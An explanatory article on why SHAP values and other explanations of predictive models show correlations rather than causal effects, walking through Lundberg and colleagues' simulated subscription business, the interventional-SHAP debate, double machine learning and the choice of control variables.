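# Scott Lundberg and colleagues on why explanations of predictive models do not show causes

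## What SHAP measures and what the 2021 article warns against

A predictive model estimates an outcome from input variables called features. A bank's model might use an applicant's income and payment history to produce a credit score. Many accurate models, such as large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for a person to read directly, so researchers have built tools that describe how each feature contributes to the model's output. One of the best known is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg created as free software. SHAP takes the difference between a single prediction and a baseline and divides it among the features. The amount it attributes to each feature is that feature's SHAP value.

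*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* (2021) warns against assuming that changing a feature with a large SHAP value would change the outcome. Lundberg wrote the article with Eleanor Dillon, Jacob LaRiviere, Jonathan Roth and Vasilis Syrgkanis when all five were at Microsoft. Its central claim is that SHAP makes the correlations a predictive model has picked up visible, but does not make them causal. A company that reads SHAP plots as a list of things to change may spend money on something that has no effect, or do the opposite of what would help.

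The article was published on Medium, in *Towards Data Science*, by 9 June 2021, when the blog *What I Read* linked to it. SHAP's documentation includes a version with runnable code, and its *Topical Overviews* page still lists it as one of three general introductions. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a page in the manual of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, likewise warns that predictive models in general measure associations well but cannot yield causal effects without strong assumptions about the data.

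Lundberg and his co-authors still recommend SHAP for finding out what a model does, diagnosing faults and winning over colleagues who distrust a model they cannot see into. They also accept that a SHAP plot can come close to a true effect when a feature varies independently of everything else that matters, as it does in an experiment, but they warn that business data seldom meet this condition.

### Prediction tasks and causal tasks

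In a prediction task, the only aim is to estimate an outcome accurately for cases like those in the training data, while in a causal task it is to learn how the outcome would change if someone changed a feature. Dillon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated subscription business, in which customers who report more software bugs are more likely to renew. This happens because people who need the product use it heavily, so they run into more bugs and report them. A finance department can use this pattern as it stands to forecast revenue, but an engineering department that added bugs to raise renewals would lose customers.

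The forecast works as long as customers go on behaving as they did before. An intervention deliberately breaks that condition by setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Once engineers start planting bugs, the number of reports no longer indicates how much a customer needs the product. Testing the model on fresh data will not reveal the problem, because those data, like the training data, come from the business without the intervention.

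### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Analysts draw a causal graph, with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects, to work out which correlations reflect an effect. Three small parts of the simulated business's graph show the most important patterns.

ad spend ← monthly usage → renewal

Monthly usage is a confounder here because it affects both ad spend (the feature of interest) and renewal (the outcome). The company spends more on advertising to heavy users, and heavy users renew more often, so ad spend and renewal rise together even though neither directly affects the other. Comparing customers with the same usage removes this source of correlation.

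sales calls → interactions → renewal

Interactions with the customer are a mediator, a variable through which sales calls affect renewal. Comparing only customers with the same number of interactions leaves out the benefit that calls produce this way, so an analyst who wants to estimate the full effect of a call has to let interactions vary.

monthly usage → ad spend ← last upgrade

In this fragment, ad spend is a collider, a variable that two others affect. Usage and the time since the last upgrade are unrelated among customers as a whole. But the company spends more on heavy users and on recent upgraders, so among customers who received about the same ad spend, the light users are mostly recent upgraders. Otherwise the company would have spent less on them. Holding a collider fixed can thus create a correlation between two unrelated variables.

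An analyst who wants the full effect should hold confounders fixed but not mediators. Confounders and mediators can produce exactly the same correlations in the data, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge of how the business works. A standard fitting procedure does not use that knowledge and relies on whichever columns reduce the prediction error, whatever their place in the graph.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

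Lundberg explained the method with a loan application in an interview on episode 335 of the Python podcast Podcast.__init__, *Build Better Machine Learning Models By Understanding Their Decisions With SHAP* (9 October 2021). Bob and Sue both apply for a car loan on a form with ten entries. Bob scores 520 and Sue 600, and only Sue gets the loan. To explain the difference, Lundberg replaces Bob's entries with Sue's one at a time and records how the score changes each time. After the tenth replacement the score is 600, so the ten changes add up to 80 points.

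The comparison with Bob is essential because an explanation always needs an alternative. In Lundberg's example, someone who blames a red light for being late to work assumes that the light could have been green. Likewise, a SHAP value means little to someone who does not know the baseline.

If the score is a simple sum of points, each replacement changes it by the same amount regardless of the order. In more complicated models, the order matters. Suppose that all 80 points depend on having both a steady job and a clean payment record, and that Bob has neither. Whichever entry changes first adds nothing, and the other adds 80. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, averages over all possible orders, so each entry gets 40. That division is fair, but it hides the fact that a steady job alone would not raise Bob's score. Lundberg calls this kind of mismatch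 between the additive summary and the model "explanation error", and advises users to check how large it is.

In ordinary use the baseline is an average over many people. Let *v*(*T*) stand for the model's average output when the features in a set *T* take the applicant's values and the remaining features vary. With *n* features in all, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*) ] / [ *n* · C(*n*−1, |*T*|) ]

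where the sum runs over every set *T* that leaves out *i*, |*T*| is the number of features in *T*, and C(*n*−1, |*T*|) counts the sets of that size. The bracket in the numerator is the change that comes from adding feature *i* to the features already in place. Dividing by the denominator weights that change by the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in *T* come before *i*. The SHAP values of all the features add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so for most models the software has to sample. For collections of decision trees, Lundberg and his co-workers found a way to calculate the values quickly without sampling.

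For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to

φᵢ = βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, *x*ᵢ the applicant's value and μᵢ the average value. Take an invented scoring rule that starts at 500, adds 2 points for each thousand dollars of income and subtracts 30 for each missed payment. If the average applicant earns $50,000 and has missed two payments, the average score is 540.

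| | Coefficient | Average | Bob's value | Bob's SHAP value | Sue's value | Sue's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 2 | 50 | 40 | −20 | 65 | +30 |
| Missed payments | −30 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +30 |
| Total score | | 540 | 520 | | 600 | |

Bob's missed payments get a SHAP value of zero, although each one lowered his score by 30 points, because he has missed exactly as many as the average applicant. The SHAP value depends on how far he is from average. To know what to change, he needs the coefficient, which gives the change in score per unit. Lundberg encountered this distinction at a hackathon that the US consumer finance regulator held on how lenders explain rejections. Afterwards, he thought applicants should get two explanations, one of what most influenced the decision and one of what they could most effectively do about it. He considers SHAP suitable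 only for the first.

Even the coefficient describes only the scoring rule. It gives the number of points Bob would gain with one fewer missed payment on his record. We cannot tell from the scoring rule whether he would then be any more likely to repay the loan, because that depends on Bob.

### The trap in "interventional SHAP"

The definition of *v*(*T*) does not specify how the remaining features should vary. Conditional averaging averages only over people who share the applicant's values on the features in *T*, which preserves the correlations in the data. Marginal averaging draws the remaining features from the whole population, whatever the applicant's values in *T* are. The two methods give the same result when the features are independent, which is why the linear formula above included that condition.

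In the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP values by conditional averaging. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they used marginal averages as an approximation, which other researchers later tried to improve. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was the right definition and that the attempts to improve it made things worse.

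Their main example has two features, each either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data the two are always equal. The model *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ returns the first feature, so the second has no influence on the output. The following calculation is for a case in which both features equal 1.

| | Conditional averaging | Marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
| *v* with neither feature known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
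| *v* with only *x*₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| *v* with only *x*₂ known | 1 | 1/2 |
| *v* with both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of *x*₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| SHAP value of *x*₂ | 1/4 | 0 |

The columns differ in the third row. Under conditional averaging, once we know that *x*₂ is 1, we also know that *x*₁ is 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1 and *x*₂ gets half the credit. Under marginal averaging, *x*₁ still varies as before, so the expected output stays at 1/2 and *x*₂ gets no credit.

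Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal version with Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. They treat the algorithm's inputs as causes of its output. Setting some inputs by hand leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so the average output is exactly the marginal average. In this sense marginal SHAP measures the effect of an intervention.

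But the intervention is on the model's inputs, which the paper represents with different symbols from the real features. An applicant's income normally matches the income entered into the model, but the hypothetical intervention changes only the entry. The outcome is likewise the model's output, which may differ from what happens in the real world. The calculation therefore doesn't require knowledge of how the real features affect one another, and it can't provide that knowledge either.

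The developers of SHAP's method for trees adopted the argument. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which proposes a variant that does build in causal assumptions about the features, calls the result "interventional Tree SHAP". A reader who sees that phrase in a manual could easily mistake interventional SHAP values for predictions of what happens when someone intervenes in the world.

Extending the two-feature example shows why they do not. Suppose *x*₂ records whether a heater is on, *x*₁ records whether its indicator lamp is lit, and the model predicts a warm room from the lamp alone. Marginal averaging gives the lamp all the credit. This describes the model correctly, because changing the lamp entry in the data changes the prediction, but unscrewing the lamp leaves the room just as warm. Conditional averaging divides the credit evenly between lamp and heater, although the model uses only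 the lamp and only the heater warms the room.

The mistake is easy to make because a causal calculation can use the same arithmetic. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noted that averaging a model's output over the other features has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to calculate a causal effect. The result is a causal effect only if the model fits well and the other features block every confounding path without including anything that the feature of interest affects. The conditions on the other features concern the causal graph, and no SHAP calculation checks them.

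Marginal averaging also has a weakness, even as a description of the model. It feeds the model combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a lit lamp on a cold heater, and the model's behaviour there may be arbitrary. Lundberg remarked in the Podcast.__init__ interview that people who design models to deceive explanation tools nearly always exploit such artificial inputs. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues in the 2019 paper do not settle the dispute. They used linear models, some on simulated data and some on smartphone motion recordings, and found that marginal SHAP values came closer than conditional ones to βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ). For a linear model, though, marginal averaging yields that expression by definition, whether or not the features are independent, so the experiments mostly show how far conditional averaging differs from it. The two-feature example is a stronger argument for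 marginal averaging, because someone who wants to know which inputs drive the output should not get an answer that credits an input with no influence on it.

### A randomized trial on the model

Lundberg made the same distinction in the interview, a few months after the Microsoft article. He said that people often train a model to learn how the world works, but an explanation only shows them how the model works. He did not deny that SHAP involves causal inference. He compared explaining a model to running a randomized controlled trial in which the experimenter varies the inputs and watches the output, but "it's on my model's inputs. It's not on the actual world."

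In his marketing example, a model predicts revenue from ad spending. SHAP shows how the model uses the spending figure, but not how much revenue an extra dollar of advertising would bring in. Confusing the two could hurt patients in a hospital. Doctors give some treatments mainly to patients who worry them, so a model trained on hospital records will predict higher risk for patients who received such a treatment. SHAP will correctly show that the treatment raised the predicted risk. If the hospital concluded that the treatment was harmful and withheld it, the sickest patients would lose care that may have been helping them.

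Asked when SHAP is the wrong choice, Lundberg said one case is when it leads people to think they can skip causal inference that they need. He considered the two compatible and said SHAP is useful inside causal inference packages, where it can help explain why a treatment works better for some people than for others. In those packages, a causal method first estimates the treatment's effect, and SHAP then describes how that estimate varies across people.

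## A simulated subscription business: SHAP compared with the true effects

Real company data almost never show the true effect of a feature, so there is nothing to check a SHAP plot against. Dillon and colleagues therefore wrote a short program that simulates customers according to rules they chose. For each of 10,000 customers, it records whether the customer renewed and eight features: sales calls, interactions, the regional economy, time since the last upgrade, discount, monthly usage, ad spend and bugs reported. How much a customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into also matter in the simulation, but Dillon and colleagues delete both columns before training because a real company could not measure them.

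They then train an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict renewal. Each tree splits the customers at most twice in a row, and training stops when more trees no longer improve predictions for customers held back for testing.

To find a feature's true effect, Lundberg and colleagues set it to the same value for all 10,000 customers, rerun the simulator, and record the average renewal rate. Everything the feature influences responds to the new value, while its own causes stay the same. Repeating this for up to 20 values of the feature gives a curve, which they draw over the SHAP plot.

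### Five features compared

The SHAP plot ranks discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the three most important features. A manager who used the plot to decide what to change would be misled about all three.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect on the log odds of renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | +0.70 from the worst economy to the best |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | 0 |
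| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | +0.175 from no discount to the maximum of 50% |
| Ad spend | More spending, more renewals | 0 |
| Sales calls | More calls, more renewals, but too weak | About +0.27 per call |

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of renewal divided by the chance of non-renewal, so zero means a 50% chance of renewal. The article shows curves without giving these numbers, so the right-hand column and the other calculations below come from the coefficients in the published code. Bogard (2021) reproduced the code in *Simulate data where SHAP values are not causal* a few months after the article appeared, with the same coefficients as today's version. The article's curves are somewhat flatter than these numbers imply because the authors average the renewal rate over all customers before converting it to log odds.

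The SHAP result for Economy matches its true effect because the simulator draws Economy at random and no other feature depends on it. Its correlation with renewal can therefore only come from its own effect.

Reporting bugs has no effect on the log odds, and running into a bug lowers them by only 0.0175. But the customers who report bugs are the ones who need the product. Under the code's rounding rule, a customer who ran into exactly one bug reports it only if product need is above zero. One extra unit of need adds 1.26 to the log odds, as much as 72 bugs would take away, so a bug report predicts higher log odds even though the bug itself lowers them.

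With Discount, the same hidden variable reverses the sign. The relevant parts of the code are

log odds of renewal = 7 × (0.18 × need + 0.05 × discount + …)

expected discount = 0.125 + 0.25 × (1 − σ(need))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Compare a customer whose need is −1 with one whose need is +1. The difference in need adds 7 × 0.18 × 2 = 2.52 to the second customer's log odds, enough to raise the chance of renewal from 22% to 78%. The first customer can expect a discount of 0.308 and the second 0.192, a gap of about 0.116. A discount larger by that amount adds only 7 × 0.05 × 0.116, or about 0.04, which would lift an even chance to 51%. The customer with the larger discount therefore remains about 2.48 behind. A model trained without the need column has no way to attribute that gap to need, and part of it ends up on the discount.

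Ad spend has a coefficient of zero in the code, but it combines information about two features that do affect renewal, monthly usage and time since the last upgrade. If the last upgrade was two or more time units ago, ad spend is monthly usage multiplied by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99. The company adds 1 for customers who upgraded between one and two units ago and 2 for those who upgraded less than one unit ago. Ad spend above 1 therefore identifies a recent upgrader, while ad spend below 1 is nearly equal to usage, so a small tree can get much of the information in both features from this one column.

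Sales calls do help, by three main routes:

| Route from one extra sales call | Calculation | Added log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 7 × 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Through Interactions | 7 × 0.015 | 0.105 |
| Through product need | 0.1 × 7 × 0.18 | 0.126 |
| Total, ignoring smaller paths | | 0.266 |

Interactions equals the number of sales calls plus an occasional extra contact, and the two counts are identical for about 82% of customers. The model can therefore assign much of a call's effect to Interactions, which is how Dillon and colleagues explain the underestimate. Their estimate is closer to the true effect when they train a model on Sales calls alone.

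Their text suggests that dropping Interactions is enough, but their code also drops the other six features. This matters because discount, monthly usage and bugs reported all depend on product need, so a model that includes them will attribute part of the 0.126 to them. The one-feature model works here only because the simulator assigns sales calls at random. If a real sales team mostly phoned customers who seemed about to leave, that model would make the calls look harmful or useless.

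### When a predictive model can be read causally

Zhao and Hastie found a link between partial dependence and back-door adjustment that gives a test for each of these features. A partial dependence curve shows the model's average output when one feature is set to a given value for everybody and the other features stay as they are. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a customer's marginal SHAP value for a feature is the curve's height at that customer's value minus the curve's average height. For such a model, the conditions for reading the curve causally also apply to the SHAP plot.

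Two of the conditions concern the causal graph, and the table shows which features meet them. A back-door path is any path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the feature of interest.

| Feature | No other feature is an effect of it | Every back-door path blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Yes | Yes |
| Ad spend | Yes | Yes |
| Sales calls | No | Yes |
| Discount | Yes | No, because of product need |
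| Bugs reported | Yes | No, because of product need and bugs faced |

The sales calls feature fails the first condition because five of the other seven features are effects of it. Such a failure can have large consequences in real data. Zhao and Hastie looked at house prices in 506 areas around Boston and found that prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres. In a model that holds the other features fixed, being very close to the centres raises the price instead. They suggest that both results may be right. Living near the centres may bring more crime, which lowers prices, while buyers comparing two otherwise identical areas will pay more for the shorter trip. The raw pattern reflects the total effect of distance, while the model reflects only the direct effect.

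Ad spend satisfies both conditions, but its SHAP plot is still wrong. Zhao and Hastie also require the model to be close to the true relationship, and the XGBoost model here is not close enough. They found a similar problem in data on 398 cars, where three kinds of model gave conflicting results on whether slower acceleration goes with better or worse fuel economy, other things equal. All three used the same columns and causal assumptions, so the conflict must come from the fitting.

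### Discount and Ad spend fail for different reasons

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call an effect identifiable if the available kind of data and a suitable set of assumptions determine a unique answer. They add that this does not tell us whether we can estimate it in practice. A SHAP plot can therefore mislead either because the columns do not contain the answer (an identification failure) or because they do but the fitted model misses it (an estimation failure).

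The effect of discounts on renewal cannot be identified from the data if nobody has recorded how much each customer needs the product. Suppose an analyst finds that customers with larger discounts renew less often. Either discounts help a little and the sales staff give them to people who hardly need the product, or discounts put customers off. Both explanations can produce the same table of data, and adding records from ten million customers would only make the estimate of the misleading correlation more precise. Double machine learning also fails here, as the next section explains.

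The wage example in scikit-learn's manual isolates this kind of failure. It simulates 10,000 people whose hourly wage depends on experience, a parent's wage, a college degree and ability. The degree adds 2.0 to the wage, and more able people are more likely to have one. A linear regression that includes ability recovers the true coefficients and explains 97.5% of the variation in wages among people it was not trained on. Without ability, it still explains 96.8%, but the coefficient for the degree is about 50% too large (about 3, calculated from the published code). An overly simple model can't be the cause, because this is ordinary linear regression without regularization.

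In the wage example, the estimated effect keeps the correct sign because ability raises both the chance of a degree and the wage. Product need raises renewal but lowers the discount, so it pushes the discount's estimated effect down, in this case below zero.

Ad spend has only two direct causes, monthly usage and last upgrade, and both are in the model. *Causal Inference* (2025) notes that adjusting for all direct causes of a feature is enough to identify its effect when every variable in the causal graph is observed. Product need is hidden here, but it affects ad spend only through monthly usage, so adjusting for the two direct causes still blocks every back-door path. Once we know a customer's usage and last upgrade, ad spend adds no information about renewal, so an ideal model would not need it.

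Dillon and colleagues attribute the model's use of it anyway to regularization. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes a training objective that always combines prediction error with a penalty on complexity. Dillon and colleagues restrict the model further with small trees and early stopping. These limits favor using one column that stands in for two.

The mechanism is easier to see in a linear model. Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, showed that regularization can badly bias an estimated effect even when the analyst has measured every confounder and the form of the model is correct. In the simplest version of their setting, with one confounder and a penalty only on the confounder's coefficient, the bias works out as

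bias = *d* · β · λ / (*S* + λ)

Here β is the confounder's effect on the outcome, λ is the strength of the penalty, and *d* is the average change in the confounder per unit of the feature of interest. *S* is the variation in the confounder that the feature does not account for, summed over all customers. The penalty shrinks the confounder's coefficient, and the model attributes the rest of the confounder's effect to the feature of interest. Suppose the feature truly has no effect and *d*, β and λ all equal 1. If *S* is 99, the feature appears to have an effect of 0.01. If the feature and the confounder are so redundant that *S* is 1, the apparent effect is 0.5.

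Randomizing the feature brings *d* close to zero and removes the problem. More data also help, because *S* grows with the number of customers. A larger sample or a lighter penalty would not correct the result for Discount.

XGBoost is not a penalized linear regression, so the formula is only an analogy. Lundberg and colleagues also did not test their explanation, for example by allowing deeper trees and checking whether the false effect of ad spend shrank. But ad spend is nearly a copy of usage for nine in ten customers, and Hahn and colleagues' result predicts biased estimates in that situation.

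Hahn and colleagues also require overlap, meaning that customers who are alike in the confounders must still differ in the feature of interest. In the simulator they differ very little, a complication the article does not mention. A customer with a usage of 0.5 and no recent upgrade always has an ad spend between 0.45 and 0.495, and nobody without a recent upgrade ever has one above 1. An analyst can therefore estimate the effect of small changes in ad spend from the data, but for a jump from 0.5 to 2 has to assume that each extra unit of spending has the same effect. For changes that large, the failure is partly one of identification, because splitting customers at an ad spend of 1 gives exactly the same groups as splitting them at an upgrade two units ago, however many customers there are.

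A newer simulation suggests that replacing SHAP with a model people can read directly would not help. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), predictive models gave too much weight to a personnel variable because it was confounded with size. The models, including those built to be transparent, did well on test data but poorly on what-if questions.

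### What redundancy clustering can detect

SHAP includes a tool that finds redundant features, and Dillon and colleagues use it throughout the article. Two features are redundant if a model could use either one and predict the outcome equally well. According to SHAP's *bar plot* page, the software measures this by training XGBoost models on pairs of features (28 pairs for eight features). It then draws a tree diagram in which a distance of 0 means complete redundancy and 1 means independence.

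In the diagram for the subscription data, Ad spend joins Monthly usage and Last upgrade, Sales calls joins Interactions, and Economy joins the rest last. An analyst without a causal graph could use this to find candidates to control for. But the diagram does not show the direction of causation, so Ad spend and its confounder Monthly usage look redundant in the same way as Sales calls and its mediator Interactions.

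Hidden confounders don't appear in the clustering. SHAP's clustering function takes a table of measured features and, optionally, the outcome, and Lundberg and colleagues removed product need from the table beforehand. Product need confounds both Discount and Bugs reported, but these two features still look fairly independent of the others, much as Economy does. Someone who took a separate branch as a sign of a trustworthy effect would be right about Economy but would also trust the misleading effect for Discount.

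Even a method designed to find confounders has to assume that all of them have been measured. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide confounding bias among measured variables. For each subset of these variables, it compares treated and untreated people, adjusting only for that subset, and calculates how far the result differs from the effect found by adjusting for all the variables. This can rank the measured confounders, but the bias that remains after adjusting for all of them is zero by definition.

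### What a simulation can prove

The simulated business shows that a standard model explained with a standard tool can get the sign of an effect wrong. This one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that such explanations show causes. Because Lundberg and colleagues wrote the simulation's rules, they know the true sign and the reason for the mistake with a certainty that no real dataset could provide.

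The simulation does not show how often such errors occur in real companies or how large they are. Lundberg and colleagues chose the coefficients, and if they had made the effect of product need much weaker or the effect of discounts much stronger, the Discount plot would have sloped the right way. Poinsot and colleagues defend synthetic experiments as essential for testing causal methods, but warn that such data contain only what researchers know how to model and leave out the "unknown unknowns". They accept simple teaching examples as a way to clarify an idea, but not as evidence that a method works in general.

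That caution applies more to the article's remedy than to its warning. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrate the remedy on one dataset, generated from one random seed, with a causal graph they know to be correct.

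## Double machine learning: when adjustment recovers an effect and when it cannot

For Ad spend, whose confounders are all in the data, Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning (double ML). The method still uses flexible prediction models, but only to remove what the controls can explain. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, set out the general theory. Their leading example has two equations:

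*Y* = θ*D* + *g*(*W*) + *U*

*D* = *m*(*W*) + *V*

*Y* is the outcome, *D* the feature of interest and *W* the set of controls. The number θ is the effect of one more unit of *D*, and *g* and *m* can be curves of any shape. *V* averages zero among customers with the same controls, and *U* averages zero among those who also have the same *D*. The condition on *U* is the causal assumption that, among customers with the same controls, nothing else that affects renewal varies systematically with ad spend.

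### From two predictions to one effect

The analyst trains one model to predict *D* from *W* and another to predict *Y* from *W*, subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and fits a straight line to the remainders. To see why the slope of that line is θ, average the first equation over customers with the same controls. Their expected outcome is θ*m*(*W*) + *g*(*W*), and subtracting it from *Y* leaves

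*Y* − [θ*m*(*W*) + *g*(*W*)] = θ*V* + *U*

The unknown curve *g* has dropped out. What remains of the outcome is θ times what remains of the feature, plus noise.

In practice both predictions are slightly wrong. Write *e*_D and *e*_Y for the errors of the two models and E for an average over customers. In a large sample the slope then comes out at about

(θ · E[*V*²] + E[*e*_D · *e*_Y]) / (E[*V*²] + E[*e*_D²])

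The two models' errors affect the estimate only after being squared or multiplied together, so small errors have a much smaller effect. With 10,000 customers, the random noise in an estimate is typically on the scale of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Suppose each model is off by about 0.046. That error would be several times larger than the noise if it went straight into the estimate, as it can when the analyst models only the outcome. The product of two such errors is about 0.002. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove more generally that each model's error can shrink fairly slowly as the data grow, provided that the product of the two errors shrinks faster than the noise.

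This argument fails if a model has fitted noise in the data of the same customers whose remainders the analyst uses. Cross-fitting prevents that. The analyst splits the customers into two halves, trains the models on one half, computes remainders for the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In a simulation with a deliberately overfitted model, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that splitting removed a substantial bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same.

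*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) separates the two ingredients in a simulation with 10,000 repetitions, using a version of the method for yes-or-no treatments.

| Method | Bias, as a share of the estimates' standard deviation | How often a 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, cross-fitting (double ML) | 8% | 94.5% |
| Both models, no cross-fitting | 23% | 91.1% |
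| Outcome model only, cross-fitting | 98% | 83.4% |
| Treatment model only, cross-fitting | 90% | 85.1% |

Most of the gain here comes from using both models. Cross-fitting alone does little for a method that relies on one.

### EconML and the test on Ad spend

Dillon and colleagues ran double ML with EconML, a free Python package. According to Microsoft Research's *EconML* page, the company's ALICE project built the package, and Dillon and Syrgkanis are among its seven named authors. Two of the article's five authors were therefore recommending their own tool. Version 0.17.0 came out on 31 July 2026. EconML now belongs to PyWhy, an open-source organization. Microsoft announced PyWhy in *DoWhy evolves to independent PyWhy model to help causal inference grow* as a new home for DoWhy, a related library, with Amazon Web Services as an early partner.

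Dillon says in *Powering Causal Inference with EconML* that the original mission was to "automate causal inference". According to the same slides, the package automates only one stage of the work, selecting and estimating the model. The user still has to frame the question, and Dillon calls assembling the data the biggest hurdle to automation.

To estimate the effect of Ad spend, the article's code runs EconML's LinearDML estimator with the other seven features as controls. The estimator fits a straight line in its last step. The code treats renewal as 0 or 1, so the line's slope is the estimated change in the probability of renewal per unit of ad spend. The p-value is 0.85, and Lundberg and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of an effect. This agrees with the simulator, where the effect is zero.

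A p-value of 0.85 means that if the true slope were zero, 85% of repeated samples would give an estimate at least this far from zero. It does not show that the slope is zero, because an imprecise estimate of a real effect can give the same p-value. Imprecision is a real concern here because double ML uses only the part of ad spend that the controls cannot predict. In the simulator, this part comes entirely from multiplying monthly usage by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99. The published code implies that this part has a standard deviation of about 0.014, compared with about 0.52 for ad spend as a whole.

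If a model predicted ad spend perfectly from the controls, the standard error with 10,000 customers would be nearly 0.3. The 95% interval for the effect of one extra unit of spending would then extend roughly 55 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish a useless campaign from a highly effective one.

The software can report a much narrower interval only if its model of ad spend is imperfect. The article's code specifies the outcome model but leaves the ad spend model at EconML's default. A straight-line model, for example, would miss the jumps in ad spend after a recent upgrade. Those jumps would stay in the remainder and make ad spend appear to vary a lot on its own. The estimate would then be right only if the outcome model had accurately removed the effect of upgrades. The test on Ad spend is therefore weaker evidence for double machine learning than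 the estimate's match with the true effect suggests.

### Why the Discount estimate has the wrong sign

For Discount, the same procedure gives a large negative effect, although discounts slightly raise renewals in the simulator. Lundberg and colleagues present this as an expected failure, because no column records product need. The omitted-variable formula shows which way the error goes. If a hidden variable affects the outcome, the slope settles not at θ but at

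θ + γδ

where γ is the effect of one unit of product need on the outcome, and δ is the average difference in need between customers who have the same controls but whose discounts differ by one unit. Need raises renewal, so γ is positive. The sales force gives larger discounts to customers with less need, so δ is negative. The error γδ is therefore negative, and it reverses the sign of the estimate whenever it is larger than θ.

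With the log odds of renewal as the outcome, the code gives θ = 0.35 and γ = 1.26. Without the controls, δ is about −6.5, so the error is about −8.2, more than twenty times the size of the true effect. Controlling for monthly usage and bugs reported removes some of this error, but it would have to remove more than 95% to make the estimate positive.

*Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024), an evaluation of the method, identifies two questions a researcher must settle before using it: whether an important confounder is missing, and whether every control belongs in the model. Researchers cannot answer either question by testing the data directly.

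### Whether to control when in doubt

As a rule of thumb, Lundberg and colleagues consider it safer to control for a feature than to leave it out, unless it is a mediator or another consequence of the feature of interest. Controlling for a feature unnecessarily tends to hide or split up a real effect, whereas leaving out a confounder tends to make a nonexistent effect appear. In their account, controlling for something that influences the feature of interest but is not a confounder only makes real effects harder to detect.

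The rule works if every doubtful feature is either a confounder or a mediator, but it does not cover colliders. Controlling for a collider can make an effect appear where there is none. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) examines 18 small causal graphs, including several in which adding a control makes a correct estimate wrong. One of its real cases is the birth-weight paradox. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern is reversed. A plausible explanation is that low weight in a non-smoker's baby must have another cause, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking. Controlling for birth weight here would make smoking look protective, not just hide part of its harm.

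The article's exception would cover birth weight, which is a consequence of smoking, but not a structure called M-bias, in which the control comes before the feature of interest. Suppose a software company assigns sales representatives to customers at random. Keen representatives give larger discounts and also persuade customers to attend a webinar. Other customers attend because they already like the product, and they renew more often.

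discount ← keen representative → webinar ← interest in product → renewal

The comparison between large and small discounts is fair without controls. Among customers who attended the webinar, however, those without a keen representative mostly came out of their own interest. They have smaller discounts and renew more, so discounts appear to reduce renewals. Webinar attendance passes the article's test for a possible confounder because the discount does not cause it.

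The size of this error depends on the strength of the links. When all variables are scaled to the same spread and the true effect is zero, the linear formula in Cinelli and colleagues' appendix gives an estimate of −0.07 if each of the four links has strength 0.5, and −0.32 if each has strength 0.7.

Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, measured the problem for double ML. They simulated 1,000 observations with 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1, and used a regularized regression to select the controls that predict either the feature or the outcome. When the relevant candidates were genuine confounders, double ML had no measurable bias, while a simpler method that looked only at the outcome did badly. With ten M-bias variables among the candidates, the error was −0.120 for double ML and −0.119 for the simpler method. Double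 ML usually selected all ten, while the simpler method usually selected five, because double ML also searches for variables that predict the feature. A single bad control among the hundred gave an error of −0.054. When that variable was instead a mediator sharing a hidden cause with the outcome, the error in the direct effect was −0.134.

Their test on real data is less conclusive. Economists who estimated the pay gap between American men and women deliberately left out marital status because they thought it was probably entangled with women's decisions about work, though they did not explain how. Hünermund and colleagues find it plausible that marital status is a mediator that shares hidden causes with wages. When they added it, double ML selected it in all six survey waves, and the estimated gap was 10.6% larger on average than in the ordinary regression without it. In 2011, for example,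 the estimate rose from 13.5% to 15.0%. Nobody knows the true gap, so calling the larger estimate an error depends on accepting their causal graph.

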